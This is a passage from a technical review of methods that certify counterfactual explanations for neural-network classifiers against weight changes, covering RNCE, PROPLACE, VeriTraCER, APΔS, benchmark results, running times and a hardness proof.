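The 2024 paper also introduced RNCE (Robust Nearest-neighbour Counterfactual Explanations), which selects counterfactuals from the training data. The bank runs the check on training records that the base model accepts, starting with the one nearest to the applicant, until one passes. If it has many applicants to advise, it can instead check all these records once, then look up the nearest passing record for each person.

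An optional line search then tries points between that record and the applicant's data. It starts 5% of the way back towards her and keeps the passing point closest to her. In the benchmark, the search helped only a little. At the larger radius, it shortened the average distance on the income data from 0.122 to 0.095 and made no visible difference on the other three datasets.

A search is complete if it finds a Δ-robust counterfactual whenever one exists. RNCE is complete provided that at least one training record in the desired class is Δ-robust. Such records are easy to find at a small radius but become rarer as the radius grows. If there are none, RNCE finds nothing, even if a Δ-robust counterfactual exists elsewhere.

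The advantage of using training records is that the advice describes a combination of features that a real person had. But the published algorithm does not hold features such as age fixed, so that person may be ten years younger than the applicant. The bank would also be showing one customer another's data. The line search avoids copying a record exactly, but it can produce a point where a yes-or-no feature has a value of 0.95. The algorithm does not round such values, and rounding them could invalidate the certificate.

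RNCE also works with more than two classes. Jiang and colleagues tested it on measurements of three iris species and on Californian house prices in three bands. None of the nearest training records in the desired class passed the check, and 75% of them on the iris data and 18% on the housing data stayed valid after retraining. All of RNCE's counterfactuals passed and stayed valid. With RNCE, the average distance rose from 0.393 to 0.438 on the iris data and from 0.032 to 0.053 on the housing data.

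### Searching against the worst network

*Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (Jiang, Lan and colleagues, 2023) treats the search as a single optimisation problem. Its method, PROPLACE, looks for the nearest counterfactual that is valid for every network in Δ and lies in a "plausible region" of realistic data.

To build this region, PROPLACE finds the k training records nearest to the applicant that pass the check. The region is the convex hull of these records and the applicant's own data, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The records keep the search near real data. But they tend to lie deep inside the accepted class, so including the applicant's own data lets the search find a counterfactual closer to her.

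PROPLACE works with a short list of networks that at first contains only the base model. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Find the nearest counterfactual in the plausible region that every network on the list accepts.
2. Find the network in Δ that gives this counterfactual the lowest margin. If the margin is zero or more, stop. Otherwise, add the network to the list and go back to the first step.

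In the two-feature example with δ = 0.1, if the only record used is (0.7, 0.9), which passes the check, the plausible region is the line from the applicant at (0.7, 0.5) to that record. The first step returns (0.7, 0.7), the nearest point that the base model accepts. The second step finds the network −1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, which rejects this point. With that network on the list, the first step returns (0.7, 0.856). The worst margin there is zero, so the search stops. A linear model with positive features needs only these two rounds because the same network is worst everywhere. With hidden layers, different counterfactuals can have different worst networks, so the list may grow longer.

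Both steps use mathematical programs, so the bank can add rules, such as keeping age fixed. Jiang and colleagues describe the second step as a MILP but treat the weights as unknowns. After the first layer, the program multiplies unknown weights by unknown node values, so it is not linear. The interval program from the previous section gives the same minimum, and the bank can recover the worst network from its solution by choosing the weights as in the completeness proof.

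PROPLACE has the same completeness condition as RNCE, because a passing training record guarantees that the plausible region contains at least one solution. The paper also proves that the search stops. Suppose a newly found network rejects the current counterfactual by more than a small tolerance t. All later counterfactuals must satisfy that network. If the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, they must all be more than t/L away from the current one. Only a limited number of points can be that far apart in a bounded region, so the number of rounds is less than

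(2RL/t + 1)^d,

where d is the number of features and R is the radius of a ball that contains all the candidates.

The proof takes L from the base model but applies it to other networks in Δ. The bank would need an L that holds for all of them, and one exists because Δ limits their weights. The bound is also far too large to predict how long a search will take. With 21 features and 2RL/t equal to only 10, it is 11²¹, or about 7 × 10²¹ rounds.

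The experiments used 50 inputs from each of four datasets: adult incomes, reoffending (COMPAS), loan defaults (GMC, for "Give Me Some Credit") and repayment of home-equity credit (HELOC). All the counterfactuals from PROPLACE and from a wrapped MILP method passed the check and were valid for all 20 retrained networks. The MILP method's counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs on the income data (0.024 against PROPLACE's 0.046) and on HELOC (0.044 against 0.057), with almost no difference on the other two datasets.

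PROPLACE's counterfactuals were more plausible. Jiang and colleagues measured plausibility with the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data is around a point and around its neighbours. A value near 1 is typical, and a value above 1.5 suggests an outlier. PROPLACE scored between 1.04 and 1.24, and the wrapped MILP method between 1.69 and 2.48. A bank that cares only about distance would do better with the wrapped method on two of these datasets, but some of the profiles that method recommended would be unlike any real customer's.

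### Training the network and the explainer together

The methods above take the network as given. Meyer, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift*, argue that the choice of network matters too. Their example is three equally accurate linear models that differ only in their biases. With the signs reversed so that a positive margin means acceptance, the margins are −x₁ + x₂ + b, where b is 2, 1.5 or 2.5. The applicant is at (4, 1), and each parameter can change by up to 2.

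With a bias of 2, the nearest certified counterfactual is (0, 0), which is 5 away from the applicant when the changes to the two features are added up. With a bias of 2.5, it is (0, 0.5), which is 4.5 away. With a bias of 1.5, there is none, because the allowed set contains a model with both weights at zero and a bias of −0.5, which rejects everyone. No search method can find one for the applicant in that case, but the bank could have chosen a different model if it had considered this during training.

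VeriTraCER trains the classifier together with an explainer, a second network that produces the counterfactuals. It builds on an earlier joint-training method called CounterNet. In each pass through the data, the explainer produces a counterfactual for every training example. Training then adjusts the classifier's weights to improve its accuracy and to reduce a robustness loss, which measures how badly the counterfactual performs under the worst allowed model. It also adjusts the explainer's weights to make the counterfactuals valid, more robust and closer to the original examples.

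Calculating this loss exactly would be too slow, so Meyer and colleagues use an upper bound. They bound the margins of the original data and of the counterfactual by linear functions of the classifier's parameters, then look for the parameter values that most weaken the counterfactual while keeping the original decision. A greedy procedure starts with the values that most favour the original decision. It then changes the parameters in order, starting with those that weaken the counterfactual most relative to the support they remove from the original decision, and stops when that decision is about to change. The resulting bound is sound but can overestimate the loss.

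The guarantee covers only the models that keep the original decision, on the reasoning that the applicant no longer needs the advice if a new model would accept her as she was. But she may already have followed it. In another of their examples, again with the signs reversed, the applicant is at (4, 1) and the counterfactual is (−4, −1). An allowed model with weights of 1 and 3 and no bias gives her original data a margin of 7 and the counterfactual a margin of −7. This model would have accepted her if she had done nothing, but it rejects her because she followed the advice. VeriTraCER can certify this counterfactual, whereas Δ-robustness rules it out.

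VeriTraCER sets a separate radius for each layer, in proportion to the size of the layer's parameters. With a fixed radius, joint training could make the guarantee easier to meet by scaling up all the weights, making the allowed changes small relative to the weights.

With VeriTraCER, 70% of test counterfactuals were certified on HELOC, 81% on Taiwanese credit-card data and 97% on data about students of an online university. The rate of "typically over 90%" given in the paper's conclusion fits only the student data. An appendix gives 79% for HELOC, still below 90%. CounterNet's rate was 26% on HELOC and zero on the other two datasets. ROAR and a method that searches for regions where the margin changes slowly scored zero on all three. However, those two methods were applied to ordinary networks, while VeriTraCER was applied to networks trained to pass certification, so the comparison doesn't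 show how much of the gain came from choosing better counterfactuals.

When the networks continued training on shifted data, 98.7% of VeriTraCER's counterfactuals stayed valid on a dataset of fetal heart traces and 99.5% on a life expectancy dataset. CounterNet reached 98.1% and 96.7% without robustness training, so the joint design may account for much of this result.

The average change to HELOC applicants' data was 0.099 for VeriTraCER, 0.107 for CounterNet and 0.032 for ROAR. On the other four datasets, VeriTraCER's counterfactuals were between 4% and 32% farther away than CounterNet's. Most of the extra distance over ROAR therefore seems to come from using a trained explainer, as VeriTraCER and CounterNet both do. A trained explainer produces a counterfactual almost instantly but doesn't search for the nearest one for each person. To use VeriTraCER, a bank must also replace its classifier,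 and it still needs another source of advice for applicants whose counterfactuals fail the check.

### What certification cost in the 2024 benchmark

Jiang and colleagues compared eleven methods on the four datasets used in the PROPLACE experiments, with networks that had two hidden layers of 6 to 20 nodes. They drew 20 inputs from each dataset, repeated this with five random seeds, and tested every counterfactual on 15 retrained networks. The comparison did not include PROPLACE or VeriTraCER.

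They aimed for two radii. The smaller was 0.02 on every dataset, which had been enough for counterfactuals to survive retraining in a trial run. The larger ranged from about 0.04 on HELOC to 0.091 on GMC and was based on how far weights moved when training continued on new data.

The HELOC results are below. NNCE returns the nearest training record that the base model accepts. RBR (Robust Bayesian Recourse) and ST-CE, which is based on work by Hamman and colleagues, aim for robustness without certifying it against weight changes. RNCE was run without the line search.

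| Method | Average distance | Certified at smaller radius | Certified at larger radius | Valid after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCE | 0.019 | 0% | 0% | 20.5% |
| PROTO | 0.024 | 0% | 0% | 39.5% |
| MCE | 0.014 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| NNCE | 0.053 | 0% | 0% | 35.9% |
| RBR | 0.038 | 0% | 0% | 58.7% |
| ST-CE | 0.078 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| ROAR | 0.454 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCE-R, smaller radius | 0.049 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
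| PROTO-R, smaller radius | 0.079 | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| MCE-R, smaller radius | 0.031 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| RNCE, smaller radius | 0.083 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GCE-R, larger radius | 0.109 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PROTO-R, larger radius | 0.163 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MCE-R, larger radius | 0.049 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RNCE, larger radius | 0.150 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MCE-R found the certified counterfactuals closest to the applicant. They were still about twice as far away as those of the plain MILP method at the smaller radius, and three and a half times as far at the larger radius. These gaps are much larger than the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.002 or less for both methods.

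The average distances on all four datasets show how much the cost varies:

| Method | Adult incomes | COMPAS | GMC | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| MCE-R, smaller radius | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| MCE-R, larger radius | 0.051 | 0.096 | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| NNCE | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.053 |
| RNCE, smaller radius | 0.057 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
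| RNCE, larger radius | 0.122 | 0.088 | 0.084 | 0.150 |
| ROAR | 0.877 | 0.388 | 0.199 | 0.454 |

At the larger radius, MCE-R's distance was twice the plain method's on GMC and more than five times the plain method's on the income data and COMPAS. GMC had the largest radius of the four datasets but the smallest increase, so the radius alone does not determine how much the distance increases. In the linear formula, the increase also depends on the size of the weights and the sum of the features.

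At the larger radius, no uncertified method except ROAR had more than 6% of its counterfactuals pass on any dataset. Between 95% and 100% of ROAR's passed, but they were 4 to 17 times as far from the original inputs as MCE-R's. They were also implausible, with average local outlier factors between 6.9 and 23.

MCE-R's counterfactuals became less plausible as the radius grew. On HELOC, the outlier factor was 1.40 for the plain MILP method, 1.94 for MCE-R at the smaller radius and 3.04 at the larger one. RNCE stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 at the larger radius on three datasets, but reached 2.78 on the income data. RNCE without the line search returns only real training records, so the records that passed on the income data must have been unusual, and advice based on such records can be unrealistic for most applicants.

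These distances treat a change of a tenth of one feature's range as equal to a change of a tenth of any other's, although one may take a person a week and the other several years. None of these experiments involved people trying to follow the advice, and the PROPLACE paper lists user studies as future work.

The smaller radius was almost always enough for the advice given to an applicant to survive retraining. MCE-R's counterfactuals for that radius were valid for the retrained networks in 99.8% of cases on COMPAS and in every case on the other three datasets. The larger radius gave a stronger proof but required bigger changes from applicants, and measured validity was already so high that it could hardly improve. ST-CE, which does not certify against weight changes, reached at least 98.7% validity on every dataset, at distances similar to RNCE's for the smaller radius.

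All of MCE-R's COMPAS counterfactuals at the smaller radius had certificates, so the 0.2% that failed did so on retrained networks outside Δ. Certified counterfactuals failed more often with logistic regression, a linear model followed by a sigmoid. For that model, Jiang and colleagues measured a radius of only 0.01 from continued training on COMPAS. Every RNCE counterfactual passed the check at that radius, but only 86% were valid after retraining, and 78% when the line search had moved them closer to the applicant.

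## How large a network can be certified exactly?

The networks in Jiang and colleagues' 2024 benchmark had at most 40 hidden nodes. A solver can check a counterfactual on a network of that size in a fraction of a second. But Marzari and colleagues, also in 2024, proved that no exact method can be fast on every network unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

### A failing network is easy to check but hard to find

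A single network in Δ that rejects a counterfactual proves that the counterfactual is not Δ-robust. The bank can check this proof by confirming that no parameter has moved by more than δ and running the counterfactual through the network once. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

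Finding a failing network can take far longer than checking one. Marzari and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Certifying a counterfactual means answering the opposite question, whether every network in Δ accepts it. This problem is coNP-complete. A "no" has a short proof, but no short proof is known for every "yes". Marzari and colleagues loosely describe this problem as NP-complete too, but the difference matters little in practice because a method that solves one problem also solves the other. Marzari and colleagues also show that computing the exact share of Δ that accepts a counterfactual is NP-hard, so they estimate it by sampling.

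### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is made of clauses, each listing three true-or-false variables or their negations. A clause holds if at least one of its entries is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold.

Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2025) give the full proof in *Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*. They turn any 3-SAT formula into a base network, a counterfactual and a radius, so that some network in Δ rejects the counterfactual exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast certification method would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

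The counterfactual is fixed, so the choice between true and false has to come from the weights. The network consists of small groups of nodes called gadgets:

- A generating gadget for each variable passes the constant 1 through a weight between −δ and δ, then through a weight of about 1/δ. Its output can be anything from 0, for false, to 1, for true.
- A discretiser gadget scores that output. The score can reach 1 only if the output is exactly 0 or 1, and it is at most 1 − δ if the output is between δ and 1 − δ.
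- Negation gadgets turn true into false and the reverse. Clause gadgets give about 1 if at least one entry is true and about 0 if none is.

For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the last node subtracts all the discretiser and clause scores from n + m + 0.5 − δ. The network accepts if the result is at least 0.5, so it rejects only if the scores add up to more than n + m − δ. This requires a nearly perfect score from every gadget.

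Take a formula with the clauses "a or b" and "not a or not b", repeating one entry in each to make three. With δ = 1/12, and with weights of 1 and −1 outside the generating gadgets, the results are:

| a | b | Discretiser scores | Clause scores | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.42 | Accept |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.42 | Reject |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.83 | 2 | 0.58 | Accept |

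The second row is a solution, and the network rejects the counterfactual. In the third row both variables are half true, which is not a real assignment, but both clauses get full scores. Only the discretisers keep the output above 0.5. Without them, half-true values would also appear to solve formulas that have no solution, such as this one with the clauses "a or not b" and "not a or b" added.

The base network has every weight at the middle of its interval, which makes every variable false. This network has to accept the counterfactual, so the all-false assignment must not satisfy the formula. The proof ensures this by adding a variable and a clause that forces that variable to be true.

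The weights in the other gadgets can also change, which makes true and false harder to distinguish. Marzari and colleagues therefore keep δ at or below 1/12. At δ = 1/12, once the discretisers have forced every variable close to 0 or 1, a clause scores at most 0.46 if it has no true entry and at least 0.53 if it has at least one.

### What the proof implies for small networks

The theorem describes the worst case as networks grow, so it does not rule out a fast check for a particular network with 40 hidden nodes. Once the MILP's on/off variables are fixed, only a linear program remains, and solvers handle those quickly. Twelve hidden nodes have 4,096 on/off combinations and 40 have about a trillion, but a solver can usually skip most of them because many nodes are always on or always off across the allowed networks.

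The networks in the proof are also unlike most trained ones. They use weights of 1/δ, which is 50 at a radius of 0.02, so even a tiny parameter change matters. The gadgets leave out most of the possible connections, and retraining cannot add them, whereas in a fully connected network it could give each of those connections a weight of up to δ. The proof therefore leaves open whether ordinary fully connected networks are as hard to certify.

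The problem is hard even at a fixed depth, because the construction needs only about six hidden layers for a formula of any length, and only their width grows. With a single hidden layer and one output node, interval propagation gives the exact answer almost instantly.

### Running times on small networks

Jiang and colleagues timed their methods in the 2024 benchmark. The table shows how many seconds each took to produce counterfactuals for 20 people. MCE is the uncertified MILP method, MCE-R is the wrapped version of MCE, and RNCE picks a training record that passes the check.

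| Method | Adult incomes | COMPAS | GMC | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| MCE-R, smaller radius | 18.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 13.1 |
| MCE-R, larger radius | 37.5 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 19.4 |
| RNCE, smaller radius | 15.6 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 32.8 |
| RNCE, larger radius | 218 | 48 | 163 | 671 |

Even the slowest of these runs took only about 34 seconds per person, which is short for advice that someone may spend a year following. Jiang and colleagues say that their wrapped methods largely inherit the running time of the generator inside them. That fits PROTO-R, which took 12 to 32 minutes for 20 people when plain PROTO took 9 to 10 minutes, but not MCE-R, which took 7 to 20 times as long as MCE at the smaller radius and 16 to 40 times as long at the larger one.

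The total time depends on how long each check takes and how many checks the method needs. A check takes longer with more inputs and more hidden nodes, since each hidden node adds an on/off variable. A larger radius can also slow each check, because more nodes may be on in some allowed networks and off in others.

The number of checks strongly affects RNCE's running time, because the method has to try more records for each person at a larger radius. Moving to the larger radius multiplied its time by 12 to 47, compared with 1.5 to 4 for MCE-R.

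Logistic regression helps separate the two causes, because it has no hidden nodes and every check is easy. On HELOC, RNCE took 1.5 seconds at a radius of 0.019 and 27.7 seconds at 0.07, so most of the increase probably came from extra checks. On the other three datasets, the times at the two radii differed by less than a second, and the larger radius was not always slower.

Checking all the training records in advance does not always save time. For about 15,500 rejected people in the income data, it cut RNCE's time from 1,306 seconds to 60, and the advance checks took almost all of those 60 seconds. On GMC, which has far more records but only about 700 rejected people, it raised the time from 42 seconds to 268. Assuming the method checked every record in the half of each dataset used for the base model, each check took about 2 to 9 milliseconds.

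The benchmark has no larger networks, so these results don't show where exact checking becomes impractical. Jiang and colleagues do list running time as a limitation for complex models, large datasets and large radii.

Marzari and colleagues also tried dividing Δ itself into pieces. Their procedure repeatedly halves the weight intervals and checks each piece, until every piece passes, fails or becomes too small to divide. On a network with only four weights, seven rounds of halving certified about 92% of the pieces and left ten undecided. As networks grow, this approach becomes unmanageable much sooner than splitting on/off states does. Halving every interval once in a network with 881 parameters would produce 2⁸⁸¹ pieces.

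### How the bounds loosen as networks grow

Fast bounds can spare the solver much of its work, but they get looser with every layer. Half the distance between a node's lower and upper bounds is its half-width. In the first hidden layer, before the ReLU, every node has a half-width of

δ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ| + 1),

where the 1 accounts for the bias. For a node in a later layer, suppose each incoming value has a midpoint cⱼ and a half-width rⱼ. If none of the node's weights is smaller than δ in absolute value, its half-width is

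|w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ + δ(c₁ + … + cₙ + 1).

Each layer multiplies the uncertainty from earlier layers by the size of its weights and adds new uncertainty from its own parameters. A wider layer adds more terms to both the inherited and the new uncertainty, and a deeper network repeats the multiplication more often. The ReLU limits this growth slightly by setting negative values to zero.

An artificial network shows how quickly this can happen. It has 10 inputs, all equal to 0.5, and 20 nodes in each hidden layer. Every node, including the output, has a bias of 0.5, weights of 0.2 on the first half of its incoming values and weights of −0.2 on the second half. The positive and negative terms cancel, so in the base model every node and the margin equal 0.5 at any depth.

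With δ = 0.005, the half-width in the first layer is 0.005 × (5 + 1) = 0.03. In the next layer, the absolute weights add up to 4 and the midpoints to 10, so the half-width is 4 × 0.03 + 0.005 × (10 + 1) = 0.175. Continuing in this way gives the following lower bounds on the margin:

| Hidden layers | Lower bound from interval propagation | True worst margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 2 | −0.255 | 0.213 |
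| 3 | −2.08 | 0.155 |
| 4 | −5.81 | 0.110 |

The counterfactual is Δ-robust at all four depths, but interval propagation can certify it only when the network has one hidden layer. As in the earlier example, the bounds don't account for nodes sharing the same inputs. In this network, a change in one layer moves all the nodes in the next together, and the positive and negative weights that follow cancel most of the change. The weights of a trained network are less regular, so less would cancel and the gap would probably be smaller.

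Loose bounds also slow down an exact solver. In the third hidden layer of this example, interval propagation bounds each node's value before the ReLU between −0.255 and 1.255. Every node in the layer is on in every allowed network, but these bounds don't prove it. Unless the solver finds tighter bounds first, it has 20 undecided on/off variables in that layer alone, with about a million combinations.

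### Why verifiers can handle larger networks when only the input changes

Researchers have worked with much larger networks when the weights stay fixed and only the input varies. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) computes explanations for image classifiers with up to 230,000 ReLU nodes and 17 million parameters. These explanations identify which pixels could change by a limited amount without altering the classification and which pixels the classification may depend on. They do not give advice to a person.

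The method repeatedly uses a verifier to check whether changing a chosen group of pixels can alter the result. The verifier uses branch and bound. It first calculates bounds on the network's outputs. If these don't settle the question, it picks a node that could be on or off, treats the two cases separately and calculates tighter bounds for each. It can process up to 2,000 cases at once on a graphics processor.

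For the largest network, computing an explanation took an average of 74 minutes for images of handwritten digits and 109 minutes for small colour photographs, based on three images of each kind. The verifier stopped working on each query after 60 seconds, which left many queries unanswered. In the average digit explanation, 249 of the 457 pixels were undecided. De Palma and colleagues note that explanations with no undecided pixels remain difficult to obtain for networks with more than tens of ReLU nodes, which is about the size of the networks in the counterfactual benchmark. Comparing 230,000 nodes with 40 therefore exaggerates the difference, because the larger figure does not refer to exact certification.

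Part of the difference is real, though. A digit image has 784 pixels that can vary, whereas a change to the weights of the largest network could involve all 17 million parameters. If only the input varies, uncertainty enters once and each later layer multiplies it by known weights, but if the weights vary, every layer adds more uncertainty. Developers had also trained the two larger networks in these experiments to make verification easier, as VeriTraCER does for counterfactuals.

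Some verifiers allow for weight changes. Jiang and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 on certifying ordinary predictions against such changes, and the star-set method described earlier propagates ranges of weights. VeriTraCER has applied this kind of bound to counterfactuals, which avoids the MILP but can reject a counterfactual that is actually Δ-robust.

Branch and bound could in principle make such bounds exact. Once a verifier has fixed each node as on or off, the interval program for weight changes is linear, as it is for input changes. The verifier could therefore split the same on/off states, although it would start from looser bounds and might need many more splits.

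## What does sampling the allowed weight changes prove?

Running a counterfactual through one network is fast, even when the network is far too large for an exact check. Marzari and colleagues' sampling method, APΔS (Approximate Plausible Δ-Shift), relies on this speed. It certifies a counterfactual for a share R of the allowed set Δ only if every network in a random sample gives it the desired output.

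APΔS draws each network by changing every parameter of the base model by a random amount, chosen independently and uniformly between −δ and δ. R is therefore a fraction of the volume of the box that Δ forms around the base model.

### How many networks to draw

Suppose a counterfactual is valid for a share p of the box. Each random network accepts it with probability p, so n independent networks all accept it with probability pⁿ. If p is below R, this probability is below Rⁿ. To have confidence α in the certificate, the bank needs Rⁿ to be at most 1 − α, which means

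n ≥ ln(1 − α) / ln R.

For R = 0.995 and α = 0.999, the required number of networks is −6.908 / −0.005013, or about 1,378.1. Marzari and colleagues use 1,378. Strictly, 1,379 are needed, but 1,378 falls short of 99.9% confidence by less than 0.0001 percentage points.

Marzari and colleagues derive the formula from a 1942 result by the statistician S. S. Wilks, which also gives the bank a lower limit on the score. If the lowest score among the 1,378 networks is 0.56, the bank can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of the networks in the box give the counterfactual a score of 0.56 or more. They write that the counterfactual then fails for at most 0.05 of the models, but the correct figure is 0.005.

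The sample size depends much more on the share than on the confidence:

| Share of the box (R) | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 | 66 | 132 |
| 99.5% | 919 | 1,379 | 2,757 |
| 99.99% | 46,050 | 69,075 | 138,149 |

No finite sample can prove that a counterfactual is Δ-robust, because that would require R to be 1.

The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a network with a million weights needs the same 1,379 draws as one with ten, although each draw takes longer. The network's activation functions also don't have to be ones that a MILP can represent, such as ReLU.

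A counterfactual that only just meets the 99.5% requirement will almost certainly fail the test. One that is valid for 99.9% of the box passes about 25% of the time, and one valid for 99.99% passes about 87% of the time.

### Random changes mostly cancel out

A linear model with 100 features shows how much weaker this guarantee is than Δ-robustness. Suppose every feature of the counterfactual equals 1 and the bias is fixed. The worst allowed change lowers every weight by δ, which reduces the margin by 100δ, so an exact certificate requires a margin of at least that much.

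In a random draw, some weights rise and others fall. A single random change has a standard deviation of δ/√3, or about 0.58δ. The sum of 100 independent changes has a standard deviation only ten times as large, about 5.8δ. The sum is close to normally distributed, so it falls more than 2.58 standard deviations, or about 15δ, below zero only 0.5% of the time. A counterfactual with a margin of about 15δ is therefore valid for 99.5% of the box. It needs a margin of about 19δ to have an even chance of passing the test with 1,378 networks.

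The gap widens as the number of features grows:

| Features, all equal to 1 | Margin needed for every model | Margin needed for 99.5% of models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ | 0.99δ |
| 100 | 100δ | 15δ |
| 10,000 | 10,000δ | 149δ |

With 100 features, a counterfactual with a margin of 50δ would pass any test the bank could feasibly run, because fewer than one network in 10¹⁸ rejects it. But the new model rejects it if retraining lowers every weight by slightly more than half of δ, an update well inside the box.

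Marzari and colleagues also found a gap on small neural networks. They compared the average radius that each method could certify, using R = 99.5% and 99.9% confidence for the sampling test:

| Dataset | Exact check | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.109 | 0.17 |
| Small-business loans | 0.108 | 0.21 |
| Credit | 0.054 | 0.15 |
| Air pollution | 0.021 | 0.06 |

The sampled radii were between 1.6 and 2.9 times the exact ones. Marzari and colleagues conclude that worst-case guarantees can be unnecessarily strict. The measurements show that the networks that reject a counterfactual take up little of the box, but they don't show that retraining avoids those networks.

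### Searching for the largest radius

The bank can test a counterfactual at a radius it has already chosen, or use APΔS to find the largest radius at which it passes. The search works as follows:

1. Test the counterfactual at a radius of 0.0001. If any network rejects it, return zero.
2. Double the radius until a test fails.
3. Try the midpoint between the largest radius that passed and the smallest that failed, and repeat until they are no more than 0.0001 apart.
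4. Return the largest radius that passed.

If the answer lies between 0.1024 and 0.2048, this takes 22 tests and about 30,000 runs through a network.

Marzari and colleagues claimed in their 2024 paper that the radius their search returns is never smaller than the exact limit, the largest radius at which the counterfactual is Δ-robust. But the search can stop just below that limit, so in the longer version they corrected the claim to allow for a shortfall of up to 0.0001. The corrected claim holds with certainty for any sample, because a Δ-robust counterfactual passes every test.

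A certificate for one radius doesn't necessarily hold for a smaller one. In a network with 881 parameters, the networks whose largest change is below 0.99δ make up 0.99⁸⁸¹ of the box, or about 0.014%. A 99.5% certificate allows 0.5% of the box to reject the counterfactual, so in principle a counterfactual could get one even if most networks with smaller changes reject it. This cannot happen with a linear model, where the share of networks that accept the counterfactual only falls as the radius grows. For other networks, the radius search offers some protection because it tests smaller radii first. A bank that tests only one radius could add a few smaller ones.

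### Generating counterfactuals with the sampling test

Marzari and colleagues generated counterfactuals using Jiang and colleagues' wrapper for the MILP generator, but replaced the exact check with sampling, drawing 1,378 new networks in each round. If their version runs out of rounds, it reports that it found no robust counterfactual instead of returning its last attempt.

They compared this with ROAR and three wrapped generators: GCE-R (which they call Wacht-R), PROTO-R and MCE-R (which they call MILP-R). The radius was 0.11 for the diabetes and small-business data, 0.05 for credit and 0.02 for air pollution. For each dataset, they generated 50 counterfactuals from a network trained on half the data, then tested them on a network trained on all of it. The table gives the average distance, followed by the share of counterfactuals that the second network accepted.

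| Method | Diabetes | Air pollution | Small-business loans | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCE-R | 0.122, 100% | 0.084, 100% | 0.023, 92% | no result |
| PROTO-R | 0.104, 96% | 0.069, 100% | 0.011, 88% | 0.300, 30% |
| MCE-R | 0.212, 100% | 0.059, 100% | 0.018, 100% | 0.031, 100% |
| ROAR | 0.078, 14% | 0.074, 34% | 0.031, 78% | 0.047, 60% |
| APΔS | 0.077, 100% | 0.042, 100% | 0.009, 100% | 0.028, 94% |

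APΔS had the shortest average distance on every dataset. The most useful comparison is with MCE-R, which uses the same generator with an exact check. Replacing that check with sampling cut the distance by 64% on the diabetes data, 50% on small-business loans, 29% on air pollution and 10% on credit.

The APΔS counterfactuals were also at least as plausible as those from MCE-R. Marzari and colleagues scored each counterfactual +1 if it resembled the surrounding data and −1 if it was an outlier. Judging by the average scores, 72% of the APΔS counterfactuals for small-business loans resembled real data, compared with 6% for MCE-R. On the diabetes data, the figures were 100% and 26%. Both methods reached 100% on the other two datasets.

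On the credit data, three of the 50 APΔS counterfactuals failed after retraining, but none of MCE-R's did. The certificates only cover parameter changes within a radius of 0.05, and the largest change was 1.28, so these failures don't contradict them. The failures do weaken the paper's claim that the shorter distances came "without sacrificing robustness". The comparison also used only one retrained network per dataset, so another training run might have given different results.

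Marzari and colleagues then varied R and α. With both at 60%, the formula requires only two random networks, and the average certified radius on the diabetes data rose from 0.17 to 2.46. Lower settings generally led to more failures after retraining. Higher settings raised the average distance between the diabetes counterfactuals and the original inputs from about 0.05 to about 0.07. On the air pollution data, however, every counterfactual was valid after retraining at every setting, so those results are not evidence that the stricter test helped.

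### Running time and larger networks

The networks in those experiments had only 81 to 371 parameters. Marzari and colleagues also applied APΔS to a larger network, TabNet, which they describe as a tabular transformer. It uses attention to select features from tabular data in a series of steps. Generating counterfactuals with a MILP would have been too slow at this size, so they used the nearest data points that TabNet put in the desired class as counterfactuals.

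| Dataset | Small network: parameters | Time | TabNet: parameters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 81 | 0.01 s | 30,992 | 5.2 s |
| Air pollution | 145 | 0.008 s | 30,676 | 9.2 s |
| Small-business loans | 199 | 0.02 s | 30,992 | 10.3 s |
| Credit | 371 | 0.01 s | 40,946 | 11.3 s |

TabNet had roughly 110 to 380 times as many parameters as the small networks and took roughly 500 to 1,150 times as long to certify. Among four TabNet models with between 30,834 and 126,066 parameters, the time grew roughly in proportion to size. Marzari and colleagues say these are the largest models in the literature on robust counterfactuals. They had no other certification method to compare with on TabNet, and they reported only accuracy, radius and time, not whether the counterfactuals stayed valid after retraining.

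The average certified radius for TabNet on the credit data was 1.8, which is hard to interpret because a network whose weights have all moved by up to 1.8 may no longer be a useful classifier. If it accepts almost everyone, it will also accept almost any counterfactual. A bank could check for this by measuring the accuracy of the random networks.

In their 2026 benchmark, Kostrzewa and Zięba ran APΔS on networks with two hidden layers of 32 nodes, which had about 1,400 to 2,100 parameters. Generating a counterfactual took a mean of 3.9 seconds and a median of 2.6. The method reached its 30-second limit in 43 of 3,093 requests. Most of these timeouts were on breast cancer data with 30 features, where APΔS returned nothing for 9.6% of requests.

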